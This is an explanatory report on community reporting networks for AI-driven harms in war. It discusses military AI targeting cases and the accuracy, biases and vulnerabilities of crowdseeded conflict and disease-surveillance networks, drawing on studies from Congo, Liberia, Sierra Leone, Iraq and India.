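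These failures need different remedies. A community reporting network could supply missing information about a house, a warehouse where displaced people have begun to sleep, or a clinic that has moved into a basement. Such places rarely have websites, and their use may change within a week. But at Minab, more reports from parents would have been no more use than the analyst's note unless someone had the authority and time to change the target file. Parents would also have risked reprisals for contacting a hostile army.

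The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to examine. For an established school, this would be cheaper and faster than a network of residents, and it would have had a good chance of flagging the school in Minab. It would do little for the families in the warehouse. An armed group could also mark its depot as a school on a public map, so someone would still have to check.

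More AI won't help much if commanders don't act on the results. US forces have an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up these errors if it simply copied existing tasks. He added that militaries don't get tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

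The civilian-harm specialists Bloomberg described are obvious recipients for local reports, since their job is to question assumptions about who is in a building. A network that wants to prevent strikes should find out whether such a team exists, whether it can have a target removed, and how quickly it works. Without one, residents can still document the dead and how the building was used, but they should not expect a warning to reach the people who choose the target.

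### Surveillance of individuals

AI can also help identify people to target. During the war in Gaza, Israel used a tool called Lavender, which at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each target and described himself as "a stamp of approval". At that pace, one officer could review 37,000 targets in about five 40-hour weeks. His experience may not have been typical. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

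A neighbour might know that a man on such a list had left Hamas years ago, or that he shared a phone with a brother who was still a member. After a strike on his home, survivors could say who had been in the house with him, but they could not see the list, the reasons he was on it or how long anyone had spent checking those reasons. Nothing in the ruins would show whether Lavender had proposed him as a target or an analyst had chosen him unaided.

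Someone who survives the encounter may notice more. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that soldiers at an Israeli checkpoint in Gaza had told the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha to step out of the crowd as he passed with his family in November 2023. They later called him by his full name, and he had no idea how they knew it. They blindfolded him and took him away for interrogation, then released him two days later and told him it had been a mistake.

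Israeli intelligence officials told the newspaper that cameras with face recognition had scanned the crowd and that an AI program had found Abu Toha on a list of wanted people. He could describe being detained by soldiers who knew his name without explaining how, but the link to AI came from the officials. His name may have been on the list before any camera scanned him. If so, the program could have recognised his face correctly, and the mistake would have been in the list.

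The checkpoint entry on the illustrative code sheet is written for residents who see guards scan a face or phone, but Abu Toha saw no scan. A better entry would also cover guards who know someone's name before seeing a document. An informer in the crowd could also give guards the name, so a resident's report should list AI involvement as "unknown". Several such reports from one checkpoint, involving strangers from different towns, would give a lawyer better grounds to ask the army what system it was using there.

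## How accurate local reports are

A lawyer with three similar reports from one checkpoint would want to know how often such reports are right, and how many people soldiers had detained there without anyone reporting it. A network can report accurately but miss many detentions, or report most detentions but also send many false reports.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose an investigator could examine every incident in a district and establish whether it was AI-driven. Each incident would then fall into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an AI-driven incident that the network reported as AI-driven, and a false negative (FN) is one that it missed. A false positive (FP) is an incident that the network wrongly reported as AI-driven, and a true negative (TN) is one that it rightly did not. Epidemiologists combine these counts into three measures:

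sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the network reports, and specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unreported. Positive predictive value is the share of reports that are true, which is usually what the person receiving a report most needs to know.

In an invented example, 2% of 1,000 incidents are AI-driven, and the network has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

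| | AI-driven | Not AI-driven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as AI-driven | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Not reported as AI-driven | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The network sends 63 reports, and only 14 of them, or 22%, are true. Its monitors are right about 95% of the ordinary incidents, but there are 49 of those for every AI-driven one, so even a small error rate produces more false reports than true ones. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the reported kind of event is among all the cases observed. With the base rate written as *p*,

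positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

BOOM found that roughly one in five of the items it debunked in India in 2025 were AI-driven. If one in five incidents were AI-driven, 78% of the same network's reports would be true.

The coordinator could require a second monitor to confirm each report before passing it on. If that monitor has the same rates and makes errors independently, on average 9.8 of the 14 true reports and 2.45 of the 49 false ones would be confirmed. The share of true reports would rise to 80%, but the network would catch only 49% of the AI-driven incidents (0.7 × 0.7). The coordinator could instead have two monitors look at every incident and pass on any that either one flags. Sensitivity would rise to 91%, but only 16% of the reports would be true.

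The better rule depends on what the recipient will do with a report. If a report only leads to a phone call to an elder, the original network finds one true case for every four or five calls, which is little work. If it leads someone to accuse a militia of faking an order, even having 80% of reports be true may not be enough. A second check also helps less when both monitors have heard the same rumour, because they tend to make the same mistake.

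These rates are hard to measure in a real district. Calculating positive predictive value requires following up the reports. Sensitivity requires finding the events that the network missed, and specificity requires counting non-events, such as quiet weeks or genuine recordings, which few organisations write down. Most published figures are therefore positive predictive values.

### Voix des Kivus in eastern Congo

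*Crowdseeding in Eastern Congo* (Van der Windt and Humphreys, 2016) is one of the few studies that tried to check a village network's reports during a war. Van der Windt and Humphreys started the network, Voix des Kivus ("Voices of the Kivus"), in August 2009 in South Kivu, a province where the army and several armed groups were active. For the first year it covered four villages, chosen to include both violent and quiet places. They then added 14 more, most of them in late 2010, drawn at random within each chiefdom.

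Each of the 18 villages had three reporters: the chief or someone he appointed, the head of the women's association or someone she appointed, and a person the community elected. The 54 reporters received phones, at least two days of training, weekly phone credit and a refund for each message. They could send a number from a sheet of coded events or describe what had happened in their own words. Nineteen had only primary schooling. Electricity was a bigger obstacle than education, since some reporters walked up to three hours to charge a phone until the project gave each village a $25 solar charger.

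The reporters described 4,623 unique events, including attacks, looting, disease, crop failures, funerals and visits by politicians. Software removed duplicates by merging identical messages from the same village if they arrived within 24 hours of each other. An attack that one reporter coded as looting and another as violence by rebels could still have been counted twice.

During the first year, a field coordinator visited every reporter at least once every two weeks with a list of that person's recent messages, and asked whether the events had happened and what was missing. Throughout the pilot, the coordinator found no false reports of major conflict events (incursions, assaults or killings), but did find numerous events that one or all of the reporters had not reported. The positive predictive value for major events was therefore probably high and the sensitivity clearly below 100%, though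 the coordinator's findings don't give a number for either. The coordinator also worked for the project, and made most of the regular visits while the network had only four villages.

At the start, only about 30% of events were reported by at least two people. Reporters told the researchers that they had informally divided the work, so they skipped some events that another reporter had already sent in. The overlap rose after the researchers asked them to stop, but fell again after the expansion, when the newer villages heard this instruction less often. A report from only one of a village's three reporters is therefore weak evidence that the other two disagree.

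Van der Windt and Humphreys also compared the messages with a survey that asked village chiefs how many events of each kind had happened in the past month. The survey recorded nearly twice as many events as the network. The gap was much larger for conflict events, of which the survey recorded 18 and the network two. But the survey covered only three of the network's villages and took place after the project had stopped paying reporters, so it is weak evidence of how well the network worked at its best. The chiefs may also have counted events from before the past month. On the other hand, they were involved in both the survey and the network, which could make the two sources agree more than independent sources would.

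The researchers report a 95% correlation between the two sources' counts after excluding one village's unusually high number of army visits. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the correlation rests on five pairs of numbers and mostly reflects that both sources recorded more non-conflict events than conflict events.

The network recorded many more attacks than appeared in news coverage. Up to December 2010 it received 1,439 messages about conflict events from its 18 villages. For the same months, the Armed Conflict Location and Events Dataset (ACLED), which researchers compile mainly from media reports, contained 27 events for all four of the territories in which those villages lie. These totals are not directly comparable, because several reporters may have written about one attack, and the network's total includes looting and fights between neighbours, which are not among the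 types of event that ACLED listed there. It is fairer to compare the 103 attacks on villages that the network recorded with the 11 acts of violence against civilians in ACLED. The network still recorded about nine times as many, from a far smaller area.

The two sources also differ on who attacked civilians. The villagers attributed 46% of the attacks to the Congolese army and 34% to rebels. In ACLED, the army carried out two of the 11 attacks and rebels carried out six. Eleven attacks are too few for reliable percentages, but the army's share in ACLED was even lower, 10%, over the longer period from 1997 to 2012. Journalists may have heard less about abuses by soldiers, or the 18 villages may have been unusually exposed to them. Without a source known to be correct, nobody can tell which account was more accurate.

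Some villages also reported far more than others. In the later months, one village sent 14 reports in total and another sent 522. Part of the difference may be real, but part probably reflects how keen the reporters were, so an analyst who compared raw totals could easily mistake frequent reporting for greater danger. In three cases, a village reported both a flood and a drought in the same month.

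Reporting also depended on continued support. After the project stopped providing the weekly credit and feedback in January 2011, messages gradually declined, reaching zero by July. An earlier crowdsourcing platform in Congo, launched in 2008, received only a handful of messages before it fell out of use, even though the violence continued. A network's sensitivity in its first, well-funded year therefore doesn't reliably predict its later sensitivity.

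### Forecasting violence in Liberia

Voix des Kivus recorded events after they happened. In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) tested whether information from villages could help anticipate violence. Their teams surveyed 242 towns and villages in three Liberian counties in three rounds, covering 2008, 2010 and 2012. In the first two rounds, they interviewed about 20 residents and four local leaders in each place. They asked about 56 possible risk factors, such as wealth, crop failure, ethnic make-up and trust between groups, and about seven kinds of violence, including murder, rape and clashes between tribes.

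A statistical model, not the residents, made the forecasts from these answers, so the study does not measure how well local people foresee violence. The researchers trained several models to predict violence in 2010 from the 2008 answers. They then used the 2010 answers to forecast violence in 2012 and published the forecasts before collecting that year's data, so they could not adjust the models to fit the results.

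The favoured model flagged 35 of the 40 communities that had violence in 2012 (88%), but it did so by flagging about 192 communities, or 79% of the total. It produced about 4.5 false alarms for every correct one and correctly identified only 22% of the communities that had no violence (its specificity). About 18% of the flagged communities had violence, compared with 16.5% of all communities. Flagging 79% of communities at random would, on average, have caught 79% of those that had violence.

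The high number of false alarms was partly deliberate. IPA's *Predicting Local Violence in Liberia*, a summary from the organisation that collected the data, explains that the researchers considered a wasted police visit less serious than an unexpected killing. A government that could visit only 40 communities would have done better by simply expecting violence in 2012 wherever it had occurred in 2010. That rule predicted only 38% of the violence but produced fewer than two false alarms for each correct prediction. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because a forecast of peace everywhere would have been right for 83% of the communities without identifying any of the violence.

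Researchers often judge such models by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen violent community than to a randomly chosen peaceful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The journal version of *Predicting local violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2017) reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74, depending on the definition of violence. The survey answers were therefore somewhat useful for predicting violence, but not enough for a peacekeeper to decide which village to visit next week.

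The best predictors of violence were the presence of minority groups in the local leadership, the size of the town and the share of residents who considered other tribes violent. Poverty and economic shocks did little to improve the predictions. Information about leadership and attitudes would have been easier to get from residents than from satellite images. The study does not show that the predictors cause violence, and earlier conflict may have led towns to include minority groups in their leadership. County officials had nominated the communities as unusually prone to disputes, so the results may not apply to more peaceful ones.

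Two of the researchers later worked on a larger test using two decades of detailed data from Colombia and Indonesia. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (Bazzi, Blair and colleagues, 2022) found that models reliably identified places with persistent violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. Even in the best cases, the models fell short of a workable early warning system. This is discouraging for forecasting AI-driven harms in the same way, because most places have no history of such harms for a model to learn from.

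### Disease reports and laboratory results

Disease surveillance allows a stricter check, because laboratory tests can often show which disease a patient had. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, aid organisations and Sierra Leone's health ministry trained 7,416 community health monitors in nine districts. The monitors were to phone a supervisor about six kinds of event, such as two sick or dead people in one household, a sick traveller or an unsafe burial. They could also report anything else unusual.

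Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015*, counted 12,126 alerts from community monitors in about seven months. Of the people reported, 287 met the official definition of a suspected, probable or confirmed case, and 16 had Ebola. The ministry knew of 53 confirmed cases in the same districts, so the monitors detected 16 of 53, a sensitivity of 30%. The published positive predictive value of 6% is the 16 Ebola cases divided by the 287 people who met the definition. Dividing by all the alerts instead gives 0.13%, or about one in 760. Both calculations are correct, so anyone comparing networks needs to know which one an evaluator used.

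The sensitivity figure is also uncertain. The 53 patients exclude any whom nobody found, so the true figure may be lower. But the evaluators also left out three patients whom monitors had reported while working as contact tracers, and counting them would raise the figure.

The network was still useful despite these numbers. It supplemented clinics, a hotline and contact tracing, and Ebola had become rare by then, which lowers the positive predictive value of any alert system. Negative tests on people who had died helped show that transmission had stopped. In Kambia district, the monitors found four of the six patients who were not on any contact tracer's list, all within one to three days of the first symptoms. Other parts of the system found the remaining two after five and seven days. Six patients are too few to prove that the monitors were generally faster. The monitors also found three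 measles clusters, although nobody had asked them to look for measles.

The alerts had two weaknesses that matter for other networks. Monitors put 95% of them under "other", often with too little detail to tell whether one of the six defined events had occurred. They also reported far more deaths than illnesses, perhaps because they feared how neighbours would react if a sick person turned out not to have Ebola. Even deaths went unreported in many places. The World Health Organization expected about 4.66 deaths per 100,000 people per day, but monitors in Moyamba district reported 3.81 and those in Pujehun reported 0.64.

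*People-centred surveillance* (Ratnayake, Tammaro and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 surveillance systems among people affected by crises and concluded that community members can recognise diseases with obvious signs. In South Kivu, volunteers visited selected households every month to record deaths. Their reports had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity above 99%. A one-off mortality survey of the same population had a sensitivity of 71%, and only 28% of the deaths it recorded were correct. The Voix des Kivus researchers used a survey to judge their network, but this result suggests that when a survey and a network disagree, the survey may be wrong.

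Reports about causes were much less accurate than reports of deaths. In a Liberian system in 2016, 82% of the reported maternal deaths were confirmed, compared with 8% of the reports of viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola. In Côte d'Ivoire, nurses confirmed 11% of 3,734 signals as suspected cases. Half of the signals concerned cholera, and the nurses confirmed none of those.

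Even reports of visible signs can be wrong. *Evaluation of community based surveillance in the Rohingya refugee camps* (van Boetzelaer, Chowdhury et al., 2020) describes a system in Bangladesh in which 140 workers visited about 97,000 households every four weeks. All 28 of their reports of sudden limp paralysis met the case definition, compared with only 10 of 71 reports of the same condition in Liberia. Training, the wording of the definition and the strictness of the check may all have contributed. Van Boetzelaer and colleagues also doubted that their network added much, because nearby clinics showed the same trends and the operation needed 354 staff.

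| Place and period | What residents reported | Share that held up | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Kivu, 2011–12 | Deaths | Over 91% | A survey, after checkers resolved differences | Ratnayake and colleagues, 2020 |
| Liberia, 2016 | Maternal deaths | 82% | Case definition | Ratnayake and colleagues, 2020 |
| Liberia, 2016 | Viral haemorrhagic fever | 8% | Case definition | Ratnayake and colleagues, 2020 |
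| Rohingya camps, 2019 | Watery diarrhoea | 89% | Case definition | Van Boetzelaer and colleagues |
| Rohingya camps, 2019 | Diphtheria | 42% | Case definition | Van Boetzelaer and colleagues |
| Sierra Leone, 2015 | Possible Ebola | 6% of those who met the case definition | Laboratory test | Ratnayake and colleagues, 2016 |

A report meets a case definition if it describes the right symptoms, but the patient may still have another disease, so a high share in this table can overstate accuracy. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*, a 2025 review, calls volunteers' alerts in Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Uganda highly accurate because 96% matched the community case definitions. *Community-based surveillance programme evaluation using the platform Nyss* (Jung, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) found match rates of 83% in one region of Somaliland and 97%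 in another. But supervisors seldom recorded what disease the patients had. They noted a positive laboratory test for only 15 of 328 alerts and did not name the disease, so the evaluators could not calculate the sensitivity.

Defining reportable events too broadly can overwhelm a network. *Strengthening community-based surveillance* (OKeeffe, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) describes health workers who looked for Ebola in Ituri, in north-eastern Congo, from late 2019. After a new cluster of cases in January 2020, the authorities widened the definition so that any illness counted as an alert. The health workers raised 6,583 alerts, and investigators accepted 190 of them, about 3%, as suspected cases. None could have led to a confirmed case, because Ebola was not spreading in the area at the time. Isolation wards ran out of space, and staff reported that care had suffered. Managers also set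 targets for the number of alerts and scolded teams that fell short, which encouraged teams to raise more alerts rather than more accurate ones.

There is little evidence on sensitivity. *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*, a systematic review from 2022, includes only two studies of community-based systems, the one in Sierra Leone and another in Ghana. The Ghanaian system detected more than 300 events that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But a later survey in Ghana, *Community-based surveillance system structures and knowledge level of community-based surveillance volunteers*, found that 35% of 1,381 communities had no volunteer. If volunteers caught 70% of events where they worked, and events were spread evenly across communities, the system would catch about 46% of all events.

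*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) pooled results from different kinds of warning system and found a positive predictive value of 36%. This figure is of little use for planning a village network because most of the systems relied on hospitals, hotlines or automated data, and individual results ranged from about 6% to 95%.

### What carries over to AI-driven harms

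Nobody appears to have measured the sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value of residents' reports of AI-driven harm. Evidence from the conflict and disease networks can only suggest which parts of such reports deserve more trust.

The accuracy found in earlier reporting projects should carry over best to reports of visible events. A monitor who reports that families have fled, a building has collapsed or an aid office has turned someone away does much the same job as the volunteers who recorded deaths in South Kivu. Voix des Kivus reporters seem to have sent no false reports of major attacks. Visible events also leave evidence that a visitor can check.

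The accuracy of local disease reporting should carry over least to AI reports about hidden causes. Ebola and malaria can both begin with a fever, and a volunteer at the bedside can't tell which disease a patient has. A villager who hears an order in a commander's voice similarly can't tell whether it comes from a voice clone or a good mimic. Identifying the cause may be even harder with AI, because people who make fakes can remove the signs that monitors have learned to look for. Ebola also has a dependable laboratory test, while detectors of synthetic media often fail on files from conflicts.

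A network may therefore never learn how many of its reports about AI were right. Suppose specialists examine the 63 reports in the invented example, confirm AI in 10, rule it out in 30 and cannot settle the other 23. The positive predictive value is then between 16% and 52%. Publishing both limits would be more honest than dropping the unsettled cases and publishing 25%, which would look more precise than the evidence allows.

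The experience in Ituri is a reason not to ask monitors to report "anything that might be AI". As convincing fakes become common, much of what people receive on their phones would fit that description. The first entry on the illustrative code sheet is narrower. It covers recordings of known people that someone doubts are genuine, which a coordinator can check. The measles clusters in Sierra Leone support including an "other" line on the sheet, provided monitors also describe what they saw.

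Organisers should also be careful about what they infer from a lack of reports, even with crowdseeding. Regular reporters in Voix des Kivus left out events, and AI-driven harms are even easier to miss because a reporter may see one without recognising it. If no monitor in a district reports a cloned voice for six months, there may have been none, or people may have thought every one they heard was real.

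An organiser could begin to measure these gaps at modest cost. Each month, a checker who has not seen the monitors' reports could visit a few randomly chosen villages, including silent ones, and list the events that residents describe. Comparing this list with the monitors' reports would give a rough estimate of their sensitivity to visible harms. To test how well monitors recognise synthetic voices, the organiser could play them genuine and cloned recordings of people who had agreed to take part, through a phone speaker with market noise in the background. This would give a sensitivity and a specificity, but the test's positive predictive value would not apply in the field, because the organiser would have chosen how many of the recordings were fake.

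## Biases in local reports and ways to correct them

A checker who visits randomly chosen villages can estimate how many events the monitors missed, but it also matters which events they missed. If monitors overlook a third of all harms at random, their reports will still tend to show which district is worst. But if they mostly overlook harms in one valley, or harms committed by their own side, the reports can make the wrong district look worst. Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't reduce this bias, meaning an error that leans in one direction, and may make the wrong answer look more certain.

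### Who reports, and from where

An organiser who recruits through contacts, as CEPO did in South Sudan, gets people who resemble those contacts. Seeking out educated people to correct this may not help against rumours. *Rumor Has It* (Greenhill and Oppenheim, 2017) surveyed people in parts of Thailand and the Philippines with active insurgencies about which unverified stories they believed. It found no evidence that education, income, age or gender determined who believed them. Schoolteachers might therefore write clearer reports than farmers but still pass on the same rumours.

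Phone coverage affects which events people hear about. Suppose 100 attacks happen within range of a mobile signal and 100 outside it, and journalists hear of 40 within range and 20 outside it. Someone who counts news stories will conclude that places with coverage have twice as much violence as places without it.

Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, looked for this effect in Afghanistan. He compared a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks with international news reports and found that attacks in places with mobile coverage were more likely to be reported. Mobile coverage seemed to go with more insurgent violence in the news data, but it made no difference in the military data.

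Weidmann also proposed a test for places that have no military records. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without a phone signal, so if the link between phones and violence comes from reporting, it should be weaker for severe attacks than for minor ones. It was weaker when he applied the test to an earlier study of Africa by Pierskalla and Hollenbach. They disagreed, ran further versions of the test, and described the results as "not suggestive of reporting bias".

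*Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* also found only a very small effect in Africa from 2008 to 2010. But it measured how precisely reports dated events, so it can't show how many events went unreported. The Afghan result is the strongest of these because Weidmann could compare the news with a nearly complete record. Researchers still dispute the size of the bias in Africa.

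All of these studies concern journalists, so they apply to community networks only by analogy. Giving monitors phones and phone credit removes part of the problem, but some areas will still have no signal. A network's coordinator can also use the severity test. If districts with good mobile coverage report five times as many false evacuation orders as other districts, but only slightly more cases in which a whole village fled, much of the difference in false orders probably comes from reporting.

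People with a signal may also keep quiet. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence* points out that, in theory, coverage protects informers from retaliation. The Taliban ordered phone towers switched off at night, apparently to stop villagers from calling in tips. When people keep quiet, the data are especially misleading, because if an armed group takes over a district and the monitors there stop writing, a map of reports will show the district becoming safer. A sudden drop in reports should therefore prompt a call to someone outside the district who has relatives there.

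### Loyalty and hope of aid

*Views of Sunni and Shia extremism*, a collection edited by Canna (2017), includes a clear example of group loyalty from the Iraqi pollster Munqith Dagher and the political scientist Karl Kaltenthaler. In summer 2016, Dagher's firm asked people in government-held parts of Iraq about the US-led air campaign against the Islamic State. Among Shia Arabs, 71% agreed that the strikes mainly targeted the Popular Mobilisation Forces, the mostly Shia militias fighting on the government's side, compared with only 38% of Sunni Arabs and 10% of Kurds. The claim was far from true, as Airwars had found only a few dozen credible cases of strikes on friendly forces among more than 10,000 strikes in Iraq.

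A network with only Shia reporters might have sent hundreds of sincere reports supporting the claim. Kaltenthaler and Dagher think the claim probably spread through stories that Shia politicians told in the Iraqi media.

In the same survey, about two-thirds of Shia Arabs, 59% of Sunni Arabs and 16% of Kurds said the strikes were inaccurate and harmed civilians. The Arab groups' harsher view was closer to what Khan and Gopal found on the ground than the Coalition's own figures were. Distrust of an army can make people more willing to believe stories about it, whether false or true.

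Hope of aid can distort reports even when nobody is fighting. The best evidence comes from *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020), an experiment with 1,345 owners of very small businesses, such as tailors and grocers, in Amravati, a city in western India. The researchers put neighbours into groups of about five and asked each person, behind a privacy screen, to rank the group by income, profits and assets. They told half of the groups that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that a high ranking would improve a person's chance of winning a $100 grant. They then compared the rankings with what each owner had said about their own finances in an earlier survey.

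The rankings were 30% to 34% less accurate when a grant was at stake. People moved their relatives and close friends up. The researchers could not rule out that some people wanted to help poorer neighbours, but that doesn't explain why they favoured family. *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) found in a separate Indian experiment that farmers also lied in favour of family and friends when their reports affected cash prizes.

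A community that expects food or cash after reporting a harm has a similar and often much stronger incentive. If villagers learn that an agency reopens the files of families whom "the system" rejected, some families with ordinary rejections will say the system rejected them.

### Rumour, and what closeness helps people to know

In late 2014, people in camps in northern Iraq read on Facebook that insurgents were less than a mile away. CDAC Network's *Rumour has it* reports that such rumours emptied camps overnight and may have sent families into greater danger. They had only minutes to decide whether to leave and could not easily check the rumours.

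Greenhill and Oppenheim found that people's worldview, how threatened they felt and their prior exposure to a rumour influenced whether they accepted it. Early warning depends on monitors who live under threat and may hear the same story from everyone they know, so even conscientious monitors are at risk of believing it.

Other evidence is more favourable to local reports. *Seeing is disbelieving*, a journal article by Daniel Silverman, Kaltenthaler and Dagher, combined Iraqi survey answers with the locations of Coalition strikes. According to Silverman's summary in the introduction to a later book, *The Problem of Factual Misinformation and Misperception in War*, Iraqis who had lived under the Islamic State or close to the strikes were significantly less likely to believe that the Coalition was mainly bombing the militias or helping the Islamic State.

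Silverman gives two reasons. People near the strikes have better information, because they and their neighbours can see what the bombs hit. They also have a stronger motive to be accurate, because a family that misjudges who is in danger may die. People far away can believe whatever suits their side with little risk to themselves.

The finding is a correlation, and Sunni Arabs, who were more likely to have lived near the strikes, also trusted the Coalition more to begin with. The conclusion depends on how well the statistical analysis separated experience from loyalty. Living near the strikes didn't remove false beliefs, since 40% of Sunni Arabs in the survey still thought that the Coalition mainly helped the Islamic State. Silverman adds evidence from Pakistan and Syria, but Colley (2026), in *When Misinformation Means the Difference Between Life and Death*, a review of the book, points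 out that the Syrian refugees rated their own ability to tell true from false. People can easily overrate this ability.

Silverman limits his argument to facts about the past and present, such as who is fighting and what they are hitting. He excludes predictions, so the studies don't directly support the idea that residents can anticipate harms. Colley also reports that closeness doesn't seem to help with climate change or vaccines. Silverman tentatively suggests that people experience the flood or the illness but can't perceive its cause.

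AI's role in a harm is also usually hidden, and residents have less reason to be accurate about it. Families who hear the commander's order need to know whether it is real, because they may have to leave that night, but they don't need to know whether AI or a human impersonator produced a fake one. Being close to a harm should therefore make residents more reliable about the harm itself, but only slightly more reliable about AI's role in it.

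### Planted reports and AI-generated floods

Some false reports are deliberate. The Toda Peace Institute's *Exploring disinformation in fragile states* describes how local, regional and international actors have planted stories in Iraq. One of them, an Iranian-aligned broadcasting union, spread false narratives during the 2021 election. A militia could use a reporting network in the same way. It might invent a threat from a rival village to bring soldiers there, or send repeated false alarms so that staff ignore a real one.

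Crowdsourcing is especially vulnerable to deception because one person with twenty SIM cards can look like twenty witnesses. AI makes this easier by varying the wording and adding a picture to each message. Suppose a coordinator receives 10 true reports a day and can check 40. If an attacker adds 500 false ones and she can't tell them apart before checking, she will on average check fewer than one true report a day, even if she correctly rejects every false report she checks.

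Nobody appears to have documented such an attack on a community reporting network. The nearest evidence comes from the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. In March, Shafaq News' *Fake war, real impact* (2026) reported that AI-generated videos and other fabricated footage of drone strikes and fires in Iraqi provinces were flooding social media. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare* says such material was spreading faster than fact-checkers could keep up. Neither source establishes how many Iraqis believed or acted on it.

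Crowdseeding limits reporting to chosen monitors, but they can still receive fabricated footage on their phones and forward it. Staff should therefore queue forwarded material separately from what monitors saw themselves, so that a large number of videos doesn't delay a call from someone who sees her neighbours packing to leave.

### Blaming AI too often and too rarely

Publicity may increase reports of AI-driven harm even when the harm itself has not changed. In a hypothetical example, monitors in a district report about 10 doubtful recordings a month and attribute two of them to AI. The month after a popular radio programme discusses voice cloning, the monitors again report 10 but attribute eight to AI. A count of "AI incidents" alone would show a fourfold increase, though the total has not changed. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but Greenhill and Oppenheim's finding on prior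 exposure makes it plausible.

The same publicity adds to the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. If a commander regrets an order he gave and claims that someone cloned his voice, his supporters in the network will be inclined to agree.

Local reports understate AI's role where people don't know that it is in use. The poet Mosab Abu Toha saw that soldiers at a checkpoint knew his name, but he didn't see a camera recognise his face. If a scoring program moves a family down an aid list, the family may never learn that the program exists.

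These errors affect different harms, so they don't cancel out. Monitors will probably attribute too many fake recordings to AI and too few detentions, strikes and refusals of aid. A table of their reports would then make AI look mainly like a misinformation problem, much as the incident databases do, even if targeting caused more deaths. Recording AI involvement separately from the visible event reduces this distortion. An organiser can also note when major AI stories were in the news, and ask agencies and police which automated systems they use. The answers may be incomplete, but residents often have no other way to find out.

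### Corrections and their costs

Choosing places at random, as Voix des Kivus did for its later villages, keeps an organiser from favouring villages near roads and phone masts. It also lets an analyst correct for a network that covers some kinds of village more than others. Suppose a region has 300 villages with a phone signal and 200 without, and a network covers 45 of the connected villages and five of the others, drawn at random within each group. The 45 connected villages report nine false evacuation orders and the other five report three. Scaling up all 12 reports together gives an estimate of 120 for the region. Scaling up each group separately gives 60 for the connected villages and 120 for the rest, or 180 in total.

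The corrected figure depends heavily on five villages, so one more or one fewer order there would change it by 40. Adding remote villages would help, but they are expensive because staff may have to visit in person where nobody can call. Random selection may also include a village where nobody is willing to report, and replacing it with one where people will report brings back part of the bias.

Recruiting people from rival groups makes their agreement more informative. If a herder and a farmer who blame each other for most things both say that a recording is false, group loyalty is unlikely to explain their agreement. But rivals can also agree because they share a prejudice against a third group or want the same food aid. They will also disagree about many events, and someone then has to spend time investigating. A coordinator who passes on only what both sides confirm will miss attacks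 that only the victims' side saw.

In a blind second check, the checker does not know what the original report said. The monthly visits to random villages already work this way for visible harms. For a recording, staff could place the doubtful message among several genuine ones by the same speaker and ask a relative who hasn't heard the rumour to pick out any that sound wrong. A blind check takes another journey or another day, so it can't guide a decision that families must make that night. It also becomes less independent with time, because villagers talk and settle on one version. Checking a random tenth of reports afterwards would still show which monitors or districts tend to err in a particular direction.

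Rewards for truthful answers were the most successful correction in the Amravati experiment. Hussam and colleagues paid some participants by a rule called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which needs no later check of the facts. Each person gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. She earns more if her prediction is close, and more if her answer is more common than the others predicted.

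For a yes-or-no question, a participant who gives a probability *y* that another person will say yes earns 2*y* − *y*² points if that person does and 1 − *y*² if not. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect 0.79 points for stating 70% and 0.75 for stating 90%, so exaggerating lowers her expected earnings. Instead of explaining this, the surveyors told participants that they could do no better than to tell the truth. That may have been wise, because Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40% when they gave people clear information about the incentives in a different payment rule.

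When a grant was at stake and people answered in private, payments more than doubled the accuracy of what they said about others. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be anywhere from roughly zero to about twice the reported size. Payments did not improve the accuracy of what people said about themselves. Letting group members see each other's answers improved accuracy only when no grant was at stake, but a conflict network could hardly publish its reporters' answers anyway.

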